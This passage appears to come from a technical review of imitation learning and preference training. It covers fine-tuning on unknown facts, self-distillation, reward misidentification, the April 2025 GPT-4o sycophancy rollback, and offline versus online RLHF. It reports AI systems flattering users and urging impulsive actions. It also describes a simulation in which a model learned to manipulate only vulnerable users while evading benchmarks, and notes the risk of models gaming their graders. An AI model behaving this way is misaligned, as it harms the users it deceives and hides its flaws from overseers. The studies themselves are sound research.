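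If nobody can consult the expert, a developer needs extra assumptions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) adapts instrumental-variable methods to offline imitation. The adapted methods are meant to use the history to recover what the expert knew, while removing noise that affected both the actions and the record. Shao tested them on simulated ticket pricing and robot control, and acknowledges that real data may not meet the methods' strong assumptions.

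### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

People who write example answers for a language model also draw on knowledge that is hidden from the model. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, argues that imitating their answers teaches the model to guess. Suppose demonstrators always know where an author was born and say so, but the model can only narrow the birthplace down to four equally likely towns. It fits the examples best by naming each town 25% of the time, as confidently as the demonstrators do. The demonstrators had no reason to say "I don't know" or look anything up, so the model doesn't learn to do these things. Gao notes that giving the model the missing information would work in theory, but people rarely notice everything they rely on.

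Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured a related effect in Google's PaLM 2-S. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each factual question 170 times, using different example prompts and some random sampling, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

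The model learned the unknown facts slowly, so stopping early, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, avoided most of the harm. Across all the runs, a simple formula fitted its accuracy on new questions well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / dataset size) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / dataset size)

After 50 passes of training only on unknown facts, accuracy on the facts the original model knew best was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training was stopped early.

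This supports Gao's argument less than it may seem to. Gao predicts that a model will invent answers to questions it can't answer, whereas Gekhman and colleagues mainly found new errors on questions the model could answer before. A study by Kang and colleagues, which Gekhman and colleagues cite, is a closer match. It found that a fine-tuned model's replies to unfamiliar questions resemble the replies paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data.

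*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers another explanation for the new errors, attributing them mainly to interference between similar facts. Teaching a model that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece caused errors about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it that a meaningless code, "Loc_fcfb42", is in Greece did not, even when the training included many such facts. The model knew neither name beforehand, so a general habit of guessing should have produced errors in both cases. But interference may not explain everything, since Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts also hurt answers about kinds of relationship missing from the training data. The coefficient there was −3.0 instead of −8.3, which suggests that a smaller part of the damage is general.

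Replacing the answers a model doesn't know with "I don't know" makes the demonstrations match its knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which the model didn't know half the facts. After 50 passes through the data, the model answered 55.6% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. When trained on the original answers, it answered every question and got 38.8% right. The replacement reduced wrong answers from 61% to 21% of all questions, while correct answers fell only from 39% to 34%.

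These experiments used one model and short answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites later controlled studies in which training on unknown facts also increased hallucination with long-form writing and instruction data. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that offline preference methods such as DPO may have a similar effect, but did not test this.

### A teacher that has seen the answer

On-policy distillation is an interactive form of imitation for language models. The student model writes a response and, at each step, learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as the correct answer. This solves the problem of training only on someone else's text, but it deliberately gives the teacher information that the student lacks.

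*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a teacher gains from seeing a correct reference solution. Starting from partial solutions on which a 1.7-billion-parameter student had failed, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. An unrelated reference solution gave the teacher no advantage, so the benefit came from the content of the correct one. The student cannot copy all of this advantage because it does not see the reference solution. Its best fit is the average of what the teacher would write across all the reference solutions that could go with the same text. If those solutions lead to different continuations, training makes the student less certain without helping it choose among them.

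*PAST* (2026) proves that a student can learn nothing from a teacher that is always correct. In its example, a response is a string of zeros and ones that counts as correct only if every digit is the same. The student picks each digit at random, so it succeeds about 0.2% of the time with ten digits. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's attempt and recommends that digit at every position, which always gives a correct string. But to the student, the recommendation is equally likely to be zero or one, which matches how it already picks digits, so it learns nothing.

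Students may also learn to behave as though they had the missing information. *DAPD* (2026) tests for this by looking for responses that assert an unsupported answer and then build a derivation as if the answer were already known. *DOPD* (2026) found that giving extra information only to the teacher helped slightly at first, but performance later declined and the student's outputs became less varied.

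The type of help the teacher receives therefore matters. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. *VC-OPD* (2026) compared four kinds of help for questions about images: the reasoning, the answer, a general caption and a cue about the part of the image that matters. The teacher's performance with each kind did not determine how much the student learned. Useful help also has to be something the student could work out from the image itself.

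This agrees with the conditions in Swamy and colleagues' theory. Their learner could find the best lever by trying levers and watching the results, but a student model halfway through a maths problem may have no comparable way to learn what the reference solution contains, however often the teacher corrects it.

### Rewards that fit the preferences but fail in use

A reward model can likewise lack information that its raters used. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose true reward they knew. They used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of movements, fitted a reward model to the labels, and trained robots with that model.

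| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward model had all the relevant information in these tests. In the feeding task, almost every recorded movement approached the mouth from the front, so lower values of the signed distance between spoon and mouth usually meant better feeding. The reward model learned to favour lower values without limit, so optimization led the robot to move the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head, where the reward model was wrong. This is mainly a coverage problem, because the data included few movements behind the head.

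Tien and colleagues next removed information about the food from the reward model's input. Success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. A robot trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food. The reward model therefore needed this information to learn what the preferences were based on, even though the robot could do the task without it. The missing variable is not strictly a confounder, since the robot's movements largely determine whether the food spills, but leaving it out still led the reward model to give weight to irrelevant joint movements.

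Asking raters for their reasons can supply some of what a bare choice leaves out. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, developed a method called ReCouPLe that uses short explanations such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and a second network turns each robot movement into a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

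φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Each part contributes to the reward. One loss trains the reason part to predict the preference by itself, using the Bradley–Terry model. Another penalizes any difference in the remainder's reward between the two movements:

(r_rest(A) − r_rest(B))²

The remainder can still describe the task, but it can no longer explain why one movement was preferred. Another term prevents the reason part from determining the whole reward.

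The main tests compared a robot handling the larger of two cubes with a robot handling the smaller one, and handling the larger cube was always preferred. In training, the larger cube was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still ranked the pairs correctly. The comparison model trained on the same four tasks without reasons.

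| Task, colours swapped | Numerical input, no reasons | Numerical input, with reasons | Camera images, no reasons | Camera images, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 70.7% | 77.3% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 100% | 100% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Place | 84.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pull | 90.7% | 86.0% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

The gains are large with camera images, where colour is easy to pick up, and modest or absent with numerical input. Giving reasons for only some of the pairs may be enough. In the picking task with numerical input, a model given reasons for a quarter of the pairs was 78.3% accurate after the colour swap, compared with 54.0% for a model trained on that task's preferences alone.

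Both studies generated their preferences by computer, and in the cube tests the stated reason was always the true one. Human raters may not know what swayed them. A rater who prefers an answer for its headings might sincerely say it was more thorough, and ReCouPLe would then associate headings more strongly with thoroughness. Language model developers could check for this by adding headings to randomly chosen answers and seeing whether raters call the same text more thorough.

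## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: when users' approval is itself a poor guide

Random assignment would have prevented many of the errors described so far, but it did not help OpenAI in April 2025. The company tested an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The update turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it should have corrected or questioned them. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

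### What OpenAI changed and how it reviewed the update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. They changed its system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, they began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

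OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like a response. This update combined fresher data, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable responses. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

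An invented example shows how weakening the primary signal and adding a biased one could together increase flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.4 below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.6 above. With β at 0.1, training on the primary signal alone multiplies the odds of flattery by e⁻⁴, or 0.018. If the developer cuts the primary signal's weight to 0.7 and gives the other 0.3 to a signal that is neutral about flattery, the factor becomes e^−2.8, and the odds are 3.3 times as high as with the primary signal alone. If the 0.3 goes to the thumbs signal instead, the factor is e⁻¹ and the odds are 20 times as high. The combined reward still scores the candid reply 0.1 higher, so a developer who checked only which reply scored higher would miss the problem.

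Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different users. Its metrics for these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because users who tried it responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but lost the argument when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

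The April changes can't account for everything that worried people about ChatGPT that spring. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in March, company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people having extraordinary conversations with the chatbot.

### Why random assignment did not reveal the problem

In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how it assigned users in the A/B test, but such tests normally assign them at random. If this one did, users' moods and habits would not have affected which model they got, so the new model itself, rather than confounding, would have caused the higher approval.

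Let A stand for approval and B for how much a response actually benefits the person, measured on the same scale. The total error from using logged approval as a guide to benefit is then

E[A | response] − E[B | do(response)] = (E[A | response] − E[A | do(response)]) + (E[A | do(response)] − E[B | do(response)])

The first bracket on the right is confounding, and the second is measurement bias. Random assignment makes the first zero but doesn't change the second. Testing more users measures their approval more precisely but doesn't show whether the response was good for them.

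The A/B test is weaker evidence that people liked the flattery itself. OpenAI compared whole models, so users may have enjoyed the fresher data and put up with the tone. Selective feedback could also have affected the result, since a warmer model may change which users leave a thumbs-up. Usage patterns avoid that problem because they cover everyone, but people may return to a product that serves them badly.

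In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help only with flattery that people eventually tire of.

The training data may also have been confounded. OpenAI has not published how it modelled the thumbs data, including how much of the conversation the reward model received, whether its input included the user's stored memory, and how much weight its score had. Suppose ChatGPT wrote a warmer reply because its stored memory showed that the user was cheerful, but the reward model never received that memory. The user's cheerfulness would then be an unobserved confounder, like the departing user's plans in the invented goodbye example. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened.

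### Training on simulated thumbs

A simulation can separate the two problems because its designers decide what every user will approve of. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on simulated conversations about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. Other language models played the users and rated the responses.

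In each round, the team collected conversations with the current model, kept the best-rated and worst-rated ones, and used them to update the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual responses marked good or bad rather than from pairs. When every simulated user would reward harmful behaviour in some situations, the model learned that behaviour within a few rounds, even though it had already been through safety training.

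In a second experiment, only 2% of the users in the personal-problem conversations were vulnerable in this way. The model could read a short history of each user that contained clues about who they were. It learned to behave harmfully with the vulnerable users and appropriately with nearly everyone else.

Unobserved confounding cannot explain this. A user's character influenced both the response and the rating, but the model's input contained the clues to that character. Within each type of user, the harmful responses did earn more approval.

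Recording the hidden variable would have fixed the invented goodbye example, but here it made the targeting possible. Suppose a harmful response raises approval by 50 percentage points among the vulnerable 2% and lowers it by 50 points among everyone else. If the model couldn't tell users apart, giving this response would lower average approval by 48 points, so training would discourage it. Training would instead reward a model that could identify the vulnerable users and give the response only to them. More accurate estimates of what each person approves of can therefore increase the harm when approval is the wrong target.

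Average scores did not reveal the problem either. On one standard sycophancy benchmark, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training with 2% vulnerable users. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training set, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler ways to earn approval.

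These results come from simulated users, so they are limited evidence about real products. Williams and colleagues argue only that a small minority of real people might give feedback like this, which is enough for their 2% result to matter. They also note that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its responses.

### Agreement that people like and agreement that is correct

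Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomized a chatbot's manner but kept the same underlying model, GPT-5.4-mini. They wrote instructions for three personas: an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. A baseline version had no persona instructions. Each of the 200 participants discussed three policy questions with one version and rated it on five-point scales. The researchers measured accuracy separately, by having a simulated user repeatedly argue for wrong answers to factual questions.

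| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants gave the most accurate version the lowest ratings. They rated the other three about equally, although accuracy under pressure ranged from 59.6% to 8.7%. So a developer who relied on these ratings would reject the most accurate version and have no reason to prefer the baseline to the strongly sycophantic one.

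The study doesn't establish that people prefer wrong answers. The participants discussed opinions, not the factual questions, and the objective persona, which disagreed more, may also have sounded colder. Varying warmth and agreement separately would show whether coldness or disagreement lowered its ratings.

In stored preference data, agreement can also correlate with approval without causing it. When a user's claim is correct, a good reply usually agrees with it, and raters usually like the reply. A reward model that can't judge the claim may learn to reward agreement in general. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this by having a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The model's judgments about inappropriate agreement matched human judgments about 92% of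 the time.

In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies from different models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. Many of the positive gaps came from cases where agreement was appropriate, so the data only weakly support the idea that raters generally reward flattery.

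Training could still amplify a modest gap. If a reward model attributed the whole HH-RLHF difference to agreement, training at β = 0.1 would raise the odds of the more agreeable reply about 35-fold.

When the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, agreement can't have earned approval by being correct. The gap for these claims was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena figure suggests that voters liked either the agreement or something that accompanied it, such as a warmer tone. The differences between datasets show that the gap depends on who rates the responses and what they think their task is.

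Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested personalization, which is relevant to OpenAI's uncertainty about memory. Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### How OpenAI's training has changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its launch reviews and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It then scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On an offline test where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

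This approach addresses measurement bias directly by measuring what approval gets wrong. Its weak point is the grader. If the same grader supplied both the training reward and the evaluation scores, the model could learn to exploit the grader's errors without the evaluation showing it. Automated graders can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked out values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour agreement, then trained a small Llama model with judges told either to emphasize or to suppress them. Emphasizing these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points relative to suppressing them.

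User behaviour still influenced GPT-5. The system card describes a router that chooses which model answers each question. OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include when users switch models and their preference rates for responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, added evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance. More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI with the update it describes, which the company says reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

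### When length is a sign of quality and when people simply like it

Response length is a simpler case of the same question. Suppose 80% of long answers are thorough but only 20% of short ones are, and readers approve of 70% of thorough answers and 40% of thin ones, whatever their length. Long answers then get approval 64% of the time and short ones 46%. The 18-point gap comes entirely from thoroughness, which confounds the link between length and approval, so padding a thin answer would not raise its chance of approval.

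In a different world, readers like length itself, regardless of thoroughness, and approve of 64% of long answers and 46% of short ones. If the log doesn't record thoroughness, the two worlds look identical. Adding padding to randomly chosen short answers would distinguish them, because approval would stay at 46% in the first world and rise to 64% in the second. In the second world, length causes approval, and a preference for it is measurement bias only if the padding doesn't help readers.

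Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, assume something like the second world. Their causal diagram has an arrow that runs from the unwanted feature straight to the human label. They want a reward that would stay the same if the feature changed and everything else about the response did not, which they call counterfactual invariance. Since nobody can observe the same answer at every length, they settle for a weaker condition, that rewards should have the same distribution at all lengths. They sort responses into bins by length and minimize

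ranking loss + λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a measure of how much two distributions differ. A higher λ made the reward model rank shorter responses higher.

In the first world, this penalty could teach the model to undervalue thoroughness. More of the long answers there are thorough, so even a perfect reward model that ignored length would score them higher on average, and the penalty would force the averages together. A "conditional" version of the method applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses, which should reduce this problem because responses within each group are closer in quality.

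The clearest results come from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They then trained language models with each reward model and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the basic penalty and 19.8% with the conditional penalty.

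The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a single response without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If the phrase were equally likely in every response, 19.8% would mean the model used it in 96.8% of responses, compared with 99.8% for the ordinary model. Real prompts probably vary, so the true reduction could be much larger. The share of individual responses containing the phrase would be a better measure. The test also has little to do with sycophancy as Bhattacharjee and colleagues define it, because the user in the prompts tentatively suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" is true.

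Strong penalties can also remove useful information. In a test on film reviews, Wang and colleagues linked positive reviews to a single concept, such as music, and trained models to classify sentiment. Average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept was 73.9% with the ordinary reward model and 88.0% with the basic penalty, but only 57.6% with the conditional penalty, which had done best on the planted phrase.

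### Splitting the representation instead of naming the feature

The penalty works only on features that a developer thinks to list. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this limitation by splitting the model's internal summary of a response into two parts and computing the reward from only the "causal" part. An adversarial network, like the one Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used, strips the "non-causal" part of anything that predicts preferences. A decoder must still be able to reconstruct the original summary from the two parts together, and a further penalty limits how much information each part holds.

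For preferred solutions to maths problems, the new reward hardly varied with length on average (the standard deviation across length bins was 0.03), while the comparison models tended to score longer solutions lower. Language models trained with the new reward got 74.0% of final answers right on two standard maths tests, compared with 67.8% for those trained with an ordinary reward model. This is useful evidence because the correctness of a maths answer doesn't depend on what raters like.

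Yang and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected dialogue responses, then tested with the phrase in 30% of each kind.

| Reward model | Accuracy with planted phrase | Change from training on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| Factored | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

The method's stated logic doesn't fully explain this success. The planted phrase strongly predicts preferences in the training data, so the adversarial network should push it into the part that determines the reward. The limit on information might not keep it out, because a short phrase takes little information to represent. Some aspect of the architecture or training evidently helped, but the labels alone can't distinguish what causes approval from what only correlates with it.

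### Raters who disagree with themselves

All of these methods assume that a rating reflects what the rater thinks. Hidden differences between raters, such as their different goals in HH-RLHF, at least involve real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect real preferences. In one dataset, a person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, one person rated two wordings of essentially the same dangerous request 100 and 0. Across pairs of prompts with equivalent meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

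Such errors are a measurement problem rather than confounding. Averaging over many raters would remove them if they were random, but the more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the others. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The flipped labels are not necessarily more accurate. If a rater scores every prompt between 90 and 100, their scores can never differ by the 15 points that count as inconsistent, so the measure may favour strict raters simply because they use only the top of the scale. Smaller panels also produce less stable majorities, and dropping the same number of raters at random would show how many verdicts flip for that reason alone. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters improves the reward models trained on their judgments. A developer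 could test this by training one reward model on all the ratings and another on the filtered ones, then comparing both with the verdicts of experts who had time to discuss each prompt.

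## DPO and online RLHF trained on the same preferences

A developer with a set of preference labels can run DPO directly on the stored responses, or fit a reward model to the labels and train the language model on its own new responses, as in online RLHF. Online RLHF usually produces better models, but the best-known experiment supporting this could not have detected hidden confounding.

### Google DeepMind's comparison

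At Google DeepMind, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two routes using the same loss function for both. They chose identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss:

L_IPO = E[(log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β))²]

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap of 1/(2β). (The paper's main text prints this target as β/2, but its appendix gives 1/(2β).) The offline version used the stored pairs. At each step, the online version sampled two new responses from the current model and labeled them with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the winner.

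The team used four datasets: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of Anthropic's data, and votes from Chatbot Arena. To have a known standard of quality, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on each dataset and used it to relabel every stored pair. For offline training, they used these labels directly. For online training, they first trained a 770-million-parameter "proxy" preference model on the same labels, then used it to judge the new responses. They also used the golden model to measure how often each trained model beat a strong baseline on 2,048 prompts.

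Training longer or with a weaker penalty moves a model further from its starting point, so Tang and colleagues compared models at equal KL divergence from it. As this divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell with both methods. This is over-optimization, in which a model keeps improving on its training objective while its responses get worse by the true standard. At equal divergence, online training generally had a higher win rate, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. The team had tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

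### Five possible explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues tested whether coverage explains the advantage of online training, which shows the model a wider range of responses. They saved every response and label from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This barely helped, except on Chatbot Arena. Training on the same data in its original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, and light shuffling did little harm. The model apparently benefited from seeing responses close to what it would write at that point in training.

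Better responses in the data did not close the gap either. When both responses in each pair came from a model that had finished online training and had a high win rate, offline training improved the starting model only slightly. It worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

The experiments also tested whether offline models were worse at telling good responses from bad ones. Each model can be used as a classifier by taking the response whose probability has risen more, relative to the starting model, as the predicted winner. Offline models classified 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly and online models less than 50%, even though the online models wrote better responses.

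Offline training reduced the probability of the preferred responses and reduced that of the rejected ones even more. This is possible because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses. Suppose both responses start at 10%, and training moves the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The preferred response is now more likely than the rejected one, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses, which perhaps nobody has rated.

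Theoretical work describes the same weakness. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the derivation of DPO drops a constraint, so DPO's loss has solutions that RLHF's objective excludes. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that DPO and RLHF can have different optima. If the data has one label for each pair, widening the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses always lowers DPO's loss, and nothing in the loss stops training at the RLHF optimum.

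The other two explanations were the loss function and model size. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with imitation of the winning response, online training still did better on most datasets. With this loss, however, training on the shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so coverage may matter more for some losses than for others. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as model size increased to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

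### Why the golden model could not reveal confounding

The golden model learned from the datasets' original human labels. If a hidden variable had made some feature look better than it was, the golden model would have learned to reward that feature. It would then have passed the error on to the training labels and, in the final evaluation, given higher scores to trained models that had picked up the spurious feature.

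The relabelling also removed any confounding relative to the golden model's preferences. That model's only inputs are the prompt and the two responses, so no hidden fact about a user can affect its labels. The experiment therefore measured how well each method recovers a preference that depends on text alone, which makes it good evidence about sampling and over-optimization but no evidence about confounding.

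A modified version of the experiment could detect unobserved confounding. The experimenters could give each simulated user a hidden state that influences both which responses enter the log and how the user rates them. They would train one model with DPO and another with RLHF on the log without the hidden state, then test both on users who receive responses at random. The invented goodbye example could serve as a template.

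### Semi-online training and other recent results

Lanchantin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a more recent model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and varied how often the model that wrote the training responses received the latest weights. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses. In online DPO, the current model wrote them at every step, and in semi-online DPO, the model writing them received the latest weights every few steps. They also tested GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

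The first two columns below show accuracy on maths problems. The other two show scores on tests of instruction following, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 61.1 |
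| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 59.1 |

Semi-online training kept nearly all the benefit of online training. On Math500, even updating every 100 steps gave 58.9%.

In the maths experiments, a program labelled the responses by checking the final answer, so no user's mood or circumstances could affect the labels. Online DPO still beat offline DPO by 5 points. A gap between the methods is therefore not a sign that the offline data was confounded.

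Other work from 2026 reports similar results. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that iterative DPO consistently beat offline DPO. The iterative method fits a preference model to the stored pairs, uses it to label new responses, and runs DPO on those, so it can improve results without new human judgments. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* compares DPO with PPO, a standard online algorithm, on Anthropic's data. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's response 42% of the time and the DPO model's response 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

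### A proof that on-policy sampling improves coverage

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) provides a theoretical explanation. Its measure of coverage, C, compares how much responses vary under the target policy with how much they vary under the policy that produced the data. C is large when the data rarely contains the differences that matter for the target policy. Offline training cannot change the initial C, but on-policy training uses its first batch to move closer to the target, which makes the next batch more informative.

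Let ε be the acceptable error in the policy's parameters, and let R limit how far the target can lie from the starting model. Leaving out constants, the number of labels required is

offline: C/ε²
on-policy: the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε)

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about a million labels offline and 39,000 on-policy. The offline figure is a worst-case lower bound, so no offline method can guarantee that fewer labels will suffice, although fewer may be enough for a particular dataset.

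The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are bounded, and that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features. It also assumes that the target policy has this form. Under these conditions, the order of the data should matter little, because a learner that fits all the saved batches together has at least as much information as one that fits only the last batch. But Tang and colleagues found that order mattered a great deal with IPO, so coverage can explain only part of the gap in real networks. The rest probably comes from how the networks train.

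The proof also requires a source of labels that exactly follows the true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that with any other source, the policy converges to that source's preferences. If the labels come from a reward model trained on confounded data, on-policy training can converge quickly to the wrong policy.

### Repairs that keep the stored data

Several methods try to get some of the benefits of online training from a fixed dataset. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, give more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to write. Each pair's DPO loss is multiplied by

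w = (π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) · (π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

On average, this gives the same loss as new samples from the current model would, provided both models can produce the same responses. The team capped the weights so that a few huge ones couldn't dominate training.

In a summarization test with a weak KL penalty, ordinary DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, while the weighted version held steady. The weights tend to shrink as the model moves away from the stored responses, so training slows down by itself. A golden reward model supplied the labels, so this test also leaves out confounding. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted model's response to the dataset's preferred one 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

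*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines three corrections. A pessimistic term discourages responses that are rare in the data, and another term penalizes length. The third correction handles bad labels by giving each preference pair its own error ξ in the log-odds and adding a penalty of λ|ξ|, so that only a few pairs should have a large error.

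*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) mixes stored pairs with newly labelled ones. It proves that the mixture can need fewer new labels than purely online training, even when the stored data alone would be inadequate. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) adds pairs of equally good responses that differ only in an unwanted feature, and picks the winner at random. Training on these "ties" pushes the feature's effect towards zero. The most useful ties are those whose two responses the model rates most differently, so a small selection of them can replace a large random set.

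### Why developers still train offline

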